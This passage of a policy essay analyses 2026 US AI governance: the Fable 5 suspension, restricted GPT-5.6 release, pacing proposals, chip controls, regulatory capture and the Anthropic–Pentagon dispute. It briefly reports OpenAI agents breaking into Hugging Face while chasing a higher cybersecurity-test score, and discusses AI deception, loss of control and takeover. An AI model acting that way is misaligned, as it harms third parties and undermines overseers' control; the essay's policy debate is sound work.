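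Other parts of the order resemble the resilience measures Kapoor and Narayanan list. These parts direct agencies to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. In May, when the order was only rumored, Kapoor and Narayanan called voluntary testing of the kind it includes a relatively mild intervention that might give defenders time to prepare.

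Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department took a much more drastic measure. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had released the two, which were versions of the same model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing.

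Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called this too minor a problem to justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would essentially stop every frontier developer from releasing new models.

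On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American users. The group included over 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, after 18 days, and access returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

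By then, Anthropic had changed its safeguards to block the reported weakness, which also increased refusals of harmless requests from programmers. It promised the government earlier access to future models, technical staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose licensing requirements if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

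Anthropic's own tests provide the best evidence for the infeasibility argument. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could do everything that had alarmed the government, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is correct, the order kept users from Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of an ability that was also available in a model anyone could download.

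### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI, without a formal order, to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release. About 20 companies got access on June 26, and the government had approved all of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government.

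After federal evaluators at CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI announced a public release for July 9. A source told reporters that the administration had approved it. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

That may be right legally, but OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after its main competitor had lost its best models overnight. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. If OpenAI knew this history, it had good reason to agree.

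In early August, officials described the finished review framework to AI companies without publishing it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access, and log who uses it.

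The framework exempts open-weight models and explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) note in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that these models didn't yet match the best American ones. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

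The table applies Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks to these measures.

| Measure | Acts before harm | Burden on people not responsible | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | Yes | Light, since review is voluntary | Partly: an executive order, but with no binding duty on developers |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Heavy: every user lost access | Yes: an immediate order with no published reasons |
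| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Yes | Moderate: most customers waited about two weeks | Yes: an informal request |
| August framework | Yes | Light for developers of closed models, none for open ones | Yes: officials keep the text secret |

The White House maintained that its system was voluntary. OpenAI said that it preferred not to stagger model releases, and that companies and officials lacked settled standards. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' main products with little warning.

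Kapoor and Narayanan warned in May about officials using sweeping powers over AI companies, and the suspension is close to what they feared. But supporters of licensing can also cite the suspension in support of their case. The United States had no licensing law in June, and the June 2 order's clause against mandatory licensing covered only that part of the order. The Commerce Department could still act under export law, without the agreed standard of danger or the deadline that a licensing statute could have required. Opponents of licensing therefore need to explain how they would limit the executive's existing powers, as well as why Congress shouldn't create new ones.

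### What a delay is worth

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. How much it helps depends on how long attackers have to wait and how fast defenders work in the meantime.

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in the software hospitals use, and defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. If attackers get an equally good model on the same day as defenders, they can choose from all 1,000. If defenders get the model first and open-weight models match it six months later, defenders will have halved the number three times, to 125. The head start also cuts total exposure over all later months to one eighth, from about 2,885 flaw-months to 361, where a flaw-month is one flaw left open for one month.

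Six months is close to current estimates for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on October 16, 2026, that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In general ability, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

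The table shows how many of the 1,000 flaws are left when attackers catch up, with the original repair rate and a slower one.

| Attackers' lag | Defenders fix half every 2 months | Defenders fix half every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 months | 250 | 794 |
| 6 months | 125 | 707 |
| 7 months | 88 | 667 |

Each extra month of delay removes about 29 percent of the flaws that would otherwise remain if repairs are fast, and about 6 percent if they are slow. Delay and resilience therefore make each other more valuable, which weakens any argument that treats them as alternatives. The slow rate is probably closer to the truth for many volunteer projects, since Anthropic knew of repairs for only 12 percent of the open-source flaws it had reported by November.

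The total number of flaws also understates the danger to any one hospital, because an attacker needs only one way in. If each hospital starts with ten of these flaws and defenders fix them at random, even at the faster rate about 74 percent of hospitals will still have at least one flaw after six months, and about 15 percent will after a year. The second six months would protect far more hospitals than the first, which is a good argument for a longer delay if a government could obtain one.

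A delay helps defenders only if they have the model. The June 2 order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. If open-weight developers keep their pace during that month, defenders have five months left instead of six, and 177 flaws remain instead of 125. Government experts could make up the difference by finding flaws and warning software owners. The June suspension also reduced defenders' time with the model by taking Mythos 5 away for two weeks from partners who were using it to repair software.

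### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer," a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner agrees with advocates of nonproliferation that AI may make mass-casualty attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society isn't ready. But Toner thinks the right response is to use each buffer well, because nobody can permanently stop a dangerous ability from spreading.

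A government can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide release. Toner favors modest delays, including the current practice of keeping new frontier models closed for months or years before open equivalents appear. A government can also start the buffer earlier by forecasting a dangerous ability before any model has it. Defenders could then use the extra time for work that doesn't require AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment, developing a universal flu vaccine, or planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack.

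Toner's position is close to that of Kapoor and Narayanan, who write that if nonproliferation can gain only a few months, the urgent task is to invest in resilience. Toner would also try to extend that delay as long as is practical. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argued in 2024 that restricting AI becomes less feasible as more developers build it, but it recommended adaptation to complement restrictions.

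Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang defended a more ambitious kind of nonproliferation in a 2025 paper on superintelligence strategy that Toner criticizes. To keep catastrophic abilities away from terrorists, they want governments to track advanced chips, developers to secure their models' weights against theft, and technical safeguards to stop models from helping attackers. A separate part of their strategy deals with rivalry between states.

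Their plan has three barriers, so it is less brittle than the single barrier Kapoor and Narayanan describe. For example, a thief who has stolen a model's weights still needs enough chips to run it. But all three barriers weaken if someone can train an equally dangerous model cheaply and publish it. Nobody would then need to steal the weights, the model might need only a few chips, and users could remove its safeguards.

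The best argument for the more ambitious plan is that defenders may never catch up in some fields. A six-month buffer would do little against an engineered virus if the vaccine takes two years. Toner concedes that a buffer might be too short, especially if AI advances very quickly and several new dangers arrive together. If biological defense is that slow and the cost of dangerous models keeps falling, neither approach is enough. A government would still want to try both, since even a short delay could give it more time to prepare hospitals.

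Toner also limits the argument to misuse. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to new weapons and tools but none of controlling machines more capable than themselves. Toner suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation talk about terrorists because their real fear, an AI takeover, sounds less respectable. They may have a better case for restricting frontier development than for keeping models from criminals, but they would have to make that case openly.

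### Chips as a bottleneck

Kapoor and Narayanan may be wrong that AI has no physical bottleneck. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips. Few companies can make these chips, and satellites can photograph the buildings that house them.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on November 6, 2026, describes one of China's largest AI data centers. The site in Inner Mongolia cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI put that at only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expects the Chinese site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

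China's difficulty is making chips. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplying these ratios puts Huawei's output of computing power at about half a percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 percent in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent.

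These figures support export controls on chips. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

Yet Chinese companies make some of the best open-weight models, which trail the American frontier by months. One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. American officials have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Distillation needs far fewer chips than developing the same ability from scratch. Preventing it requires controlling who can use closed models, which is the escalation that Kapoor and Narayanan predict.

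Chips also differ from uranium in that every bomb needs its own uranium, while a model needs to be trained only once and can then be copied by anyone with the weights. A chip shortage limits how many large models a country can train and how many copies it can run, but it doesn't keep a finished model from a criminal who needs only one copy. Toner considers chip controls useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a frontier-scale data center. So Kapoor and Narayanan could be right that chip controls won't stop dangerous abilities from spreading, even if the controls slow a rival government's attempt to build the most powerful AI.

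American companies' use of Chinese models makes open-weight models even harder to restrict. In a November 2026 report covered by The Record, the Republican chairs of two House committees found that startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

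The August framework can't do much about such models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework was never the right tool for them because it depends on developers cooperating before release. Two other experts worried that it could help Chinese companies by burdening only closed American models. The administration has considered other measures, including trade restrictions and a rule allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches.

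The committee chairs recommend banning Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models to replace them. The ban would protect particular uses, much as sector regulation does. Building up American models would make more capable open-weight models available, which would help American companies depend less on China but make it harder to keep the same abilities from criminals.

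## The case against pausing or slowing frontier development

Nonproliferation limits who can obtain powerful AI, whereas a pause would temporarily stop everyone, including the leading companies, from building more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have opposed pauses since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, called for one in an open letter. Over 1,000 researchers, technologists and public figures quickly signed it, asking AI companies to go six months without training any model more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

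### The reply to the 2023 letter

In their AI Snake Oil response, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a pause would do nothing about harm from models already in use. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. Users had also tricked nearly every chatbot into leaking confidential details. Fixing these problems required work on existing products, whether or not anyone trained a new model.

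Narayanan and Kapoor also made an early version of their case against nonproliferation, arguing that the letter treated AI too much like nuclear weapons or human cloning. A compressed GPT-3-class model could already run on a 2020 MacBook. They expected new dangers to come mainly from the thousands of apps that developers were building around existing models, and recommended product safety and consumer protection law instead of a pause.

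The laptop example shows that nobody can take back an ability once it is cheap, but it is weaker evidence against a pause. GPT-3 was nearly three years old by then, and only a few companies could afford to train anything better than GPT-4. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, but for a different reason: nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. That reason no longer applied once models could do these things.

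In their 2025 Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in AI methods is "not directly relevant" to AI's effects. Two more objections follow from the rest of their program. A pause would need much the same enforcement as nonproliferation, and it would delay tools that defenders could use.

The deployment argument works well for jobs and productivity, where a new model changes little until firms reorganize, but badly for misuse. Slow diffusion doesn't delay attackers, so it matters a great deal when a model is developed.

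The argument also depends on what counts as deployment. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No customer was using them. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that OpenAI had deployed the agents by giving them a way to reach the internet. But then a rule about how AI companies use their own models would be a rule about deployment, and the argument would be no reason to reject it.

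### What people proposed in 2026

Most of the new proposals are for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which employees of AI companies signed in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. It doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. The 1,386 signers eventually included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

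Daniel Eth, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour. If AI research doesn't accelerate sharply, pacing in this sense would restrict very little.

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as their employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

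On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law under which a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The more a new model would speed up a company's research, the more time the company loses during such a wait. Suppose the model would double the research speed. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 30 days with the model, so it loses 30 days. In general, a wait of w days sets the company back w(1 − 1/s) days, where s is the factor by which the model would speed up research. A 60-day wait therefore sets the company back about three days if the model would speed up research by 5 percent, and 54 days if it would speed it up tenfold.

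The rule would therefore slow companies only a little if AI contributes modestly to AI research, as Narayanan and Kapoor's first tests suggest, and most if AI contributes a lot. That makes it more robust, by their own standard, than most restrictions. The hard part would be deciding what counts as improving a future model. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data, and nobody considers that dangerous.

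In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would limit computing power instead. Their group, AI Futures Project, wants companies to log every job their chips run, classify each by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish independently audited totals. Companies would then move computing power away from capability research. In one example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and other research, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent.

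Larsen and Dean's actual proposal is stricter, with a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027. But because the cap is a share, it allows more computing power as the total grows. If the company in the example doubled its computing power every year, 15 percent of the total would be more computing power than the original 64 percent in a little over two years.

AI Futures Project has estimated how much delay several of these measures would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the figures for the waiting periods and for Anthropic's decision to postpone the main training run of its next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the postponement was from November to January.

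| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |
| 15 percent cap on computing for capability research | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

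An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in capability caused by AI improving itself. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies apply the waiting periods to every model improvement. Lifland warns that these estimates are highly uncertain. Postponing the training run causes so little delay because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published their November essay between Amodei's two and named none of these proposals in it. They did complain that some of the AI industry's strongest critics rely mainly on slowing improvements in capability to keep society safe. They conceded that a slower pace of change "can buy valuable time", but they were referring to people who limit AI's adoption. Their reason, that people can use the time to shape a technology's effects, applies just as well to slower development. A year earlier, Kapoor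 had joined the *AI 2027* team in recommending that governments prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement, a goal close to the purpose of Amodei's waiting period.

### Which objections apply to pacing

Neither pausing nor slowing frontier development would fix products already on the market. But a city can still audit hiring software while a national law limits frontier research, so this is a reason not to pause or slow development only if one effort takes attention or money from the other.

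The enforcement objection is weaker against pacing than against nonproliferation, because inspectors would have to watch only the few companies able to train frontier models rather than keep a finished model from every criminal. But they would have no authority over foreign companies. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," a Treasury official said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

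Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and less valuable research to steal. This is plausible while Chinese companies are following American ones, but it would stop being true if they caught up. Also, if Anthropic sold a new model during the waiting period, a Chinese developer might use it for research that Anthropic itself was not allowed to do.

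A full pause would delay better tools for finding software flaws or designing vaccines. Amodei, who expects AI to be among the best defenses against AI, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." His waiting period would avoid much of this delay because it restricts the use of a new model for AI research but lets hospitals and banks use it. The computing cap would delay better models for everyone but leave more computing power for running existing ones. That might be worthwhile for software security, since volunteer maintainers need help fixing flaws more than they need a better way to find them.

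By the criteria Kapoor and Narayanan listed in their Knight Institute reply to Derek Thompson, pacing also looks less extraordinary than the government's suspension of Fable 5 in June. A pacing law would act partly on anticipated harm, but it would burden the companies whose work creates the danger, and Congress would have to pass it. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training as well as releases, under a defined procedure. An agency with that power could still abuse it. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) and technology analyst Ben Thompson's *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) raise a separate worry about what the leading companies would gain.

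Somebody also has to decide when a pause ends. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to stop AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. He thinks pacing could work better because a government could adjust the speed of AI progress to what institutions can handle, much as health officials tried to "flatten the curve" of COVID-19 cases. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar complaint about Derek Thompson's unspecified restrictions. The complaint applies to the employees' statement, which sets no limits, but much less to a 15 percent cap.

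### What slow institutions imply

Supporters of pacing can use the program's main premise to argue for slowing down. If hospitals, schools and legislatures take decades to adapt, they are the institutions that most need extra time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that AI development may have to slow down so that society can "harden" against new capabilities. Laura Weidinger, a Google researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, even used the comparison with electricity to argue that people should introduce such a transformative technology carefully.

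The table applies this argument to the earlier example of hospital software, again starting with 1,000 flaws and measuring exposure in flaw-months. It shows what happens if a slowdown keeps attackers from getting the AI they need for a year.

| Defenders fix half the flaws every | Flaw-months without a delay | Prevented by a year's delay | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2,885 | 2,840 | 45 |
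| 12 months | 17,312 | 8,656 | 8,656 |
| 10 years | 173,123 | 11,593 | 161,530 |

A one-year delay prevents about four times as much exposure for the slowest defenders as for the fastest, so the argument is right about who benefits most. But the delay removes only 7 percent of the slowest defenders' exposure, compared with 98 percent of the fastest defenders', so an institution that needs decades to adapt would still be in nearly as much danger afterward. The calculation also assumes that defenders keep working at the same speed, though some might put off repairs if the threat seemed further away.

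Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that holding back new models would only postpone learning, because institutions adapt by using a technology, as factory owners did with electric motors. But AI still assists only a small share of American work hours, so most organizations, including hospitals and offices, could keep learning from current models during a pause.

The same premise suggests that a year without better AI models should do little harm to most of the economy, just as a better dynamo would have done little for factories that hadn't reorganized. The LessWrong post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* similarly argues that a slowdown would be annoying but not critical if AI isn't about to transform the world. Some people would still lose a great deal, such as patients whose treatment depends on a drug that only a better model would find. But the program's account of diffusion implies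 that most of the benefits would arrive at about the same time anyway, so its case against slowing down has to rest mainly on the cost of enforcement and the danger of giving governments or companies more power.

Slower development might speed up adoption. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supports pacing on the principle that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." For example, a company that spends six months testing a model and training its staff could get more use from that work if the model isn't out of date by the end. In Larsen and Dean's example, the computing power available to customers also rises by a factor of about 2.7, which should make AI cheaper or easier to get. No country has tried pacing, so its effect on adoption is a guess. Slower research could also delay the gains in reliability that many cautious users are waiting for.

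### Whether a short slowdown is enough

People who most fear a loss of control tend to think these proposals do too little. Larsen and Dean themselves call a year's delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. In July, AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate."

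Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an agreement between the two countries. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

Kapoor and Narayanan could cite this as the escalation they warned about, since a proposal to wait 60 days leads to a demand to wait many years. But Lifland states his aims openly, and a legislature could adopt the waiting period without accepting the rest. The two measures also address different problems. A hospital can use a year to replace old equipment and add a second login step. Nobody knows how long researchers need to learn to control a superintelligence, so nobody can say whether one more year would make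 much difference.

Audited reports on computing would be useful under either view, and Narayanan and Kapoor could support them more easily than any other part of Larsen and Dean's plan. The reports would show how much of its computing power each company uses to make AI more capable, which outsiders now mostly have to guess. They would also let a company that slowed down prove it to its competitors, without requiring any company to slow down.

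## Harms that skeptics attribute to catastrophe-driven policy

Skeptics think catastrophe-driven policy, meaning rules justified mainly by the prospect of mass-casualty misuse or loss of control, could do serious harm even if it achieved its purpose. They see many side effects in such rules. For example, audited computing reports would let a company prove that it had slowed down, but they would also help rivals enforce a private agreement to compete less.

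Much of the harm would be gradual. In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list "systemic" risks, including growing inequality, worse working conditions, mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and concentrated power. They compare their emphasis to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive catastrophes, in which an uncontrollable superintelligence openly takes over, and accumulative ones, in which AI gradually adds vulnerabilities and weakens economic and political institutions. Kasirzadeh's accumulative account depends largely on attackers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor worry about "the current path of capitalism." They also consider these harms very serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

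On this view, a rule that makes an AI takeover less likely can still leave society worse off if it also makes a few companies more powerful. But gradual harms aren't always a reason to have fewer rules, because companies can accumulate power without help from regulators.

### Fewer developers

Skeptics argue that if a license to develop powerful models is expensive or hard to get, fewer companies will develop them, and more hospitals, banks and offices will depend on each model. A flaw in one model would then affect more of these institutions at once.

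Suppose eight companies have equal shares of the market, and each has a 4 percent chance per year of a serious flaw that affects all its customers. On average, flaws affect 4 percent of customers a year. If licensing leaves four companies with the same failure rate, the average is still 4 percent, but each failure affects a quarter of the market instead of an eighth. That is worse if large failures do disproportionate damage, for example because so many of a city's hospitals are affected at once that the others can't take all their patients. But if licensing also halved each company's failure rate, the average would fall to 2 percent, and a government would have to choose between fewer failures and smaller ones.

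Frontier AI development was already concentrated without a licensing requirement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, estimated that five to ten American companies were building frontier AI, at costs of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Amodei argued in a post on X that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation, and that open-weight models help only a little because they shift power to whoever has the most chips. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames concentration entirely on regulation, but it also means that a badly designed rule would make an existing problem worse.

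Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research needs. A university researcher can study an open-weight model's internal workings without anyone's permission, but can usually only send questions to a closed one. Researchers at the company that built the closed model can study its internals, but their employer decides what they may publish.

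A law could reduce this problem by requiring companies to let outside evaluators test their models, as Amodei proposes. They would see the newest models, which are months ahead of open-weight models. But someone would have to choose the evaluators, and a small approved group could not replace thousands of researchers who can check one another's work. The objection is therefore much stronger against a ban on open-weight models than against a rule that requires testing.

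### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, criticized the law that Amodei outlined on November 30 as regulatory capture. He called the required assessments and audits "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He said they wouldn't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

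A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of a startup that earns $40 million. The burden also depends on the number of models. A large developer with one family of models might need one assessment, while a company that customizes 30 small models might need 30.

Amodei has answered this kind of charge by saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. He cites California's SB 53, which he says exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The exemption is slightly narrower than that, since smaller companies that train a model above the law's computing threshold still have to report serious incidents. But a $500 million cutoff does answer much of Sacks's objection, because the $20 million in the example could never exceed 4 percent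 of a covered company's revenue.

Exempting smaller models would leave out some that could help criminals. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about these models too, especially ones that users can download and customize until few safeguards remain. Covering them, however, would impose the burdens Sacks describes. Amodei's proposal of lighter tests for models behind the frontier is a reasonable compromise, but his law would still need to specify how far behind a model must be to qualify.

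Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that safety is the companies' main concern. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. A company's selfish motive is a good reason to read its proposal carefully, but it doesn't establish whom the resulting law would help. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the White House's testing framework, yet the final version burdened their closed models and exempted open-weight ones.

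Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin 2026). Liability doesn't require a startup to pay for an audit before it has customers. But a startup that couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster has too little reason to prevent one. Liability may also discourage useful development, as Narayanan and Kapoor note.

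### The antitrust suit

Companies can also restrict competition without a law. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. Amodei had published his first essay on pacing on September 12, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed with it the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes the subscribers' claim that this amounted to an illegal agreement to improve AI more slowly than competition would require, and that it makes their subscriptions worth less.

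The economic argument is sound. If rival carmakers agreed to delay better engines, they would harm drivers in much the same way as price fixing does. Such agreements are unstable because each company gains by secretly breaking them, so the members need a way to monitor one another, as they would under a safety agreement.

The legal argument looks harder to win. American antitrust law forbids competitors from making such agreements, but it generally allows them to reach similar decisions separately. The subscribers must therefore show that four executives who publicly endorsed an essay had committed their companies to something. Amodei had seen this difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety discussions. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one.

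The subscribers who are suing do not object to companies asking Congress for safety rules or an antitrust exemption, and their lead lawyer warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements control its safety. A law that set the pace for every company would largely resolve their complaint. It would reduce the risk of collusion but add some risk of regulatory capture, because the companies would have a reason to lobby over the details.

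### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Kapoor and Narayanan warn about escalating government powers in their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Derek Thompson. Their example is the decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage national security systems.

The dispute began over a contract for Anthropic's Claude models, which American defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those bans as well. Otherwise, he would designate it a risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude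 without them.

Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

Two courts then reached opposite conclusions under different laws. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticized it in the press. The judge also found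 it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating with Anthropic and were discussing the use of its Mythos model. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier under the ruling.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

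The government used laws about military suppliers to punish a company for keeping restrictions. This was not catastrophe-driven policy, so it is poor evidence that AI safety rules cause harm. It is much better evidence of what officials with broad discretion may do when they are angry at a company.

At the hearing, two appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI, along with the government's distrust of the supplier, could justify designating Anthropic a supply risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This reasoning should worry supporters of licensing in particular, because every frontier model is unpredictable to some extent. If a licensing law counted that as a danger, an official could find a reason to reject any model, and might choose which ones to reject based on the company's relations with the government.

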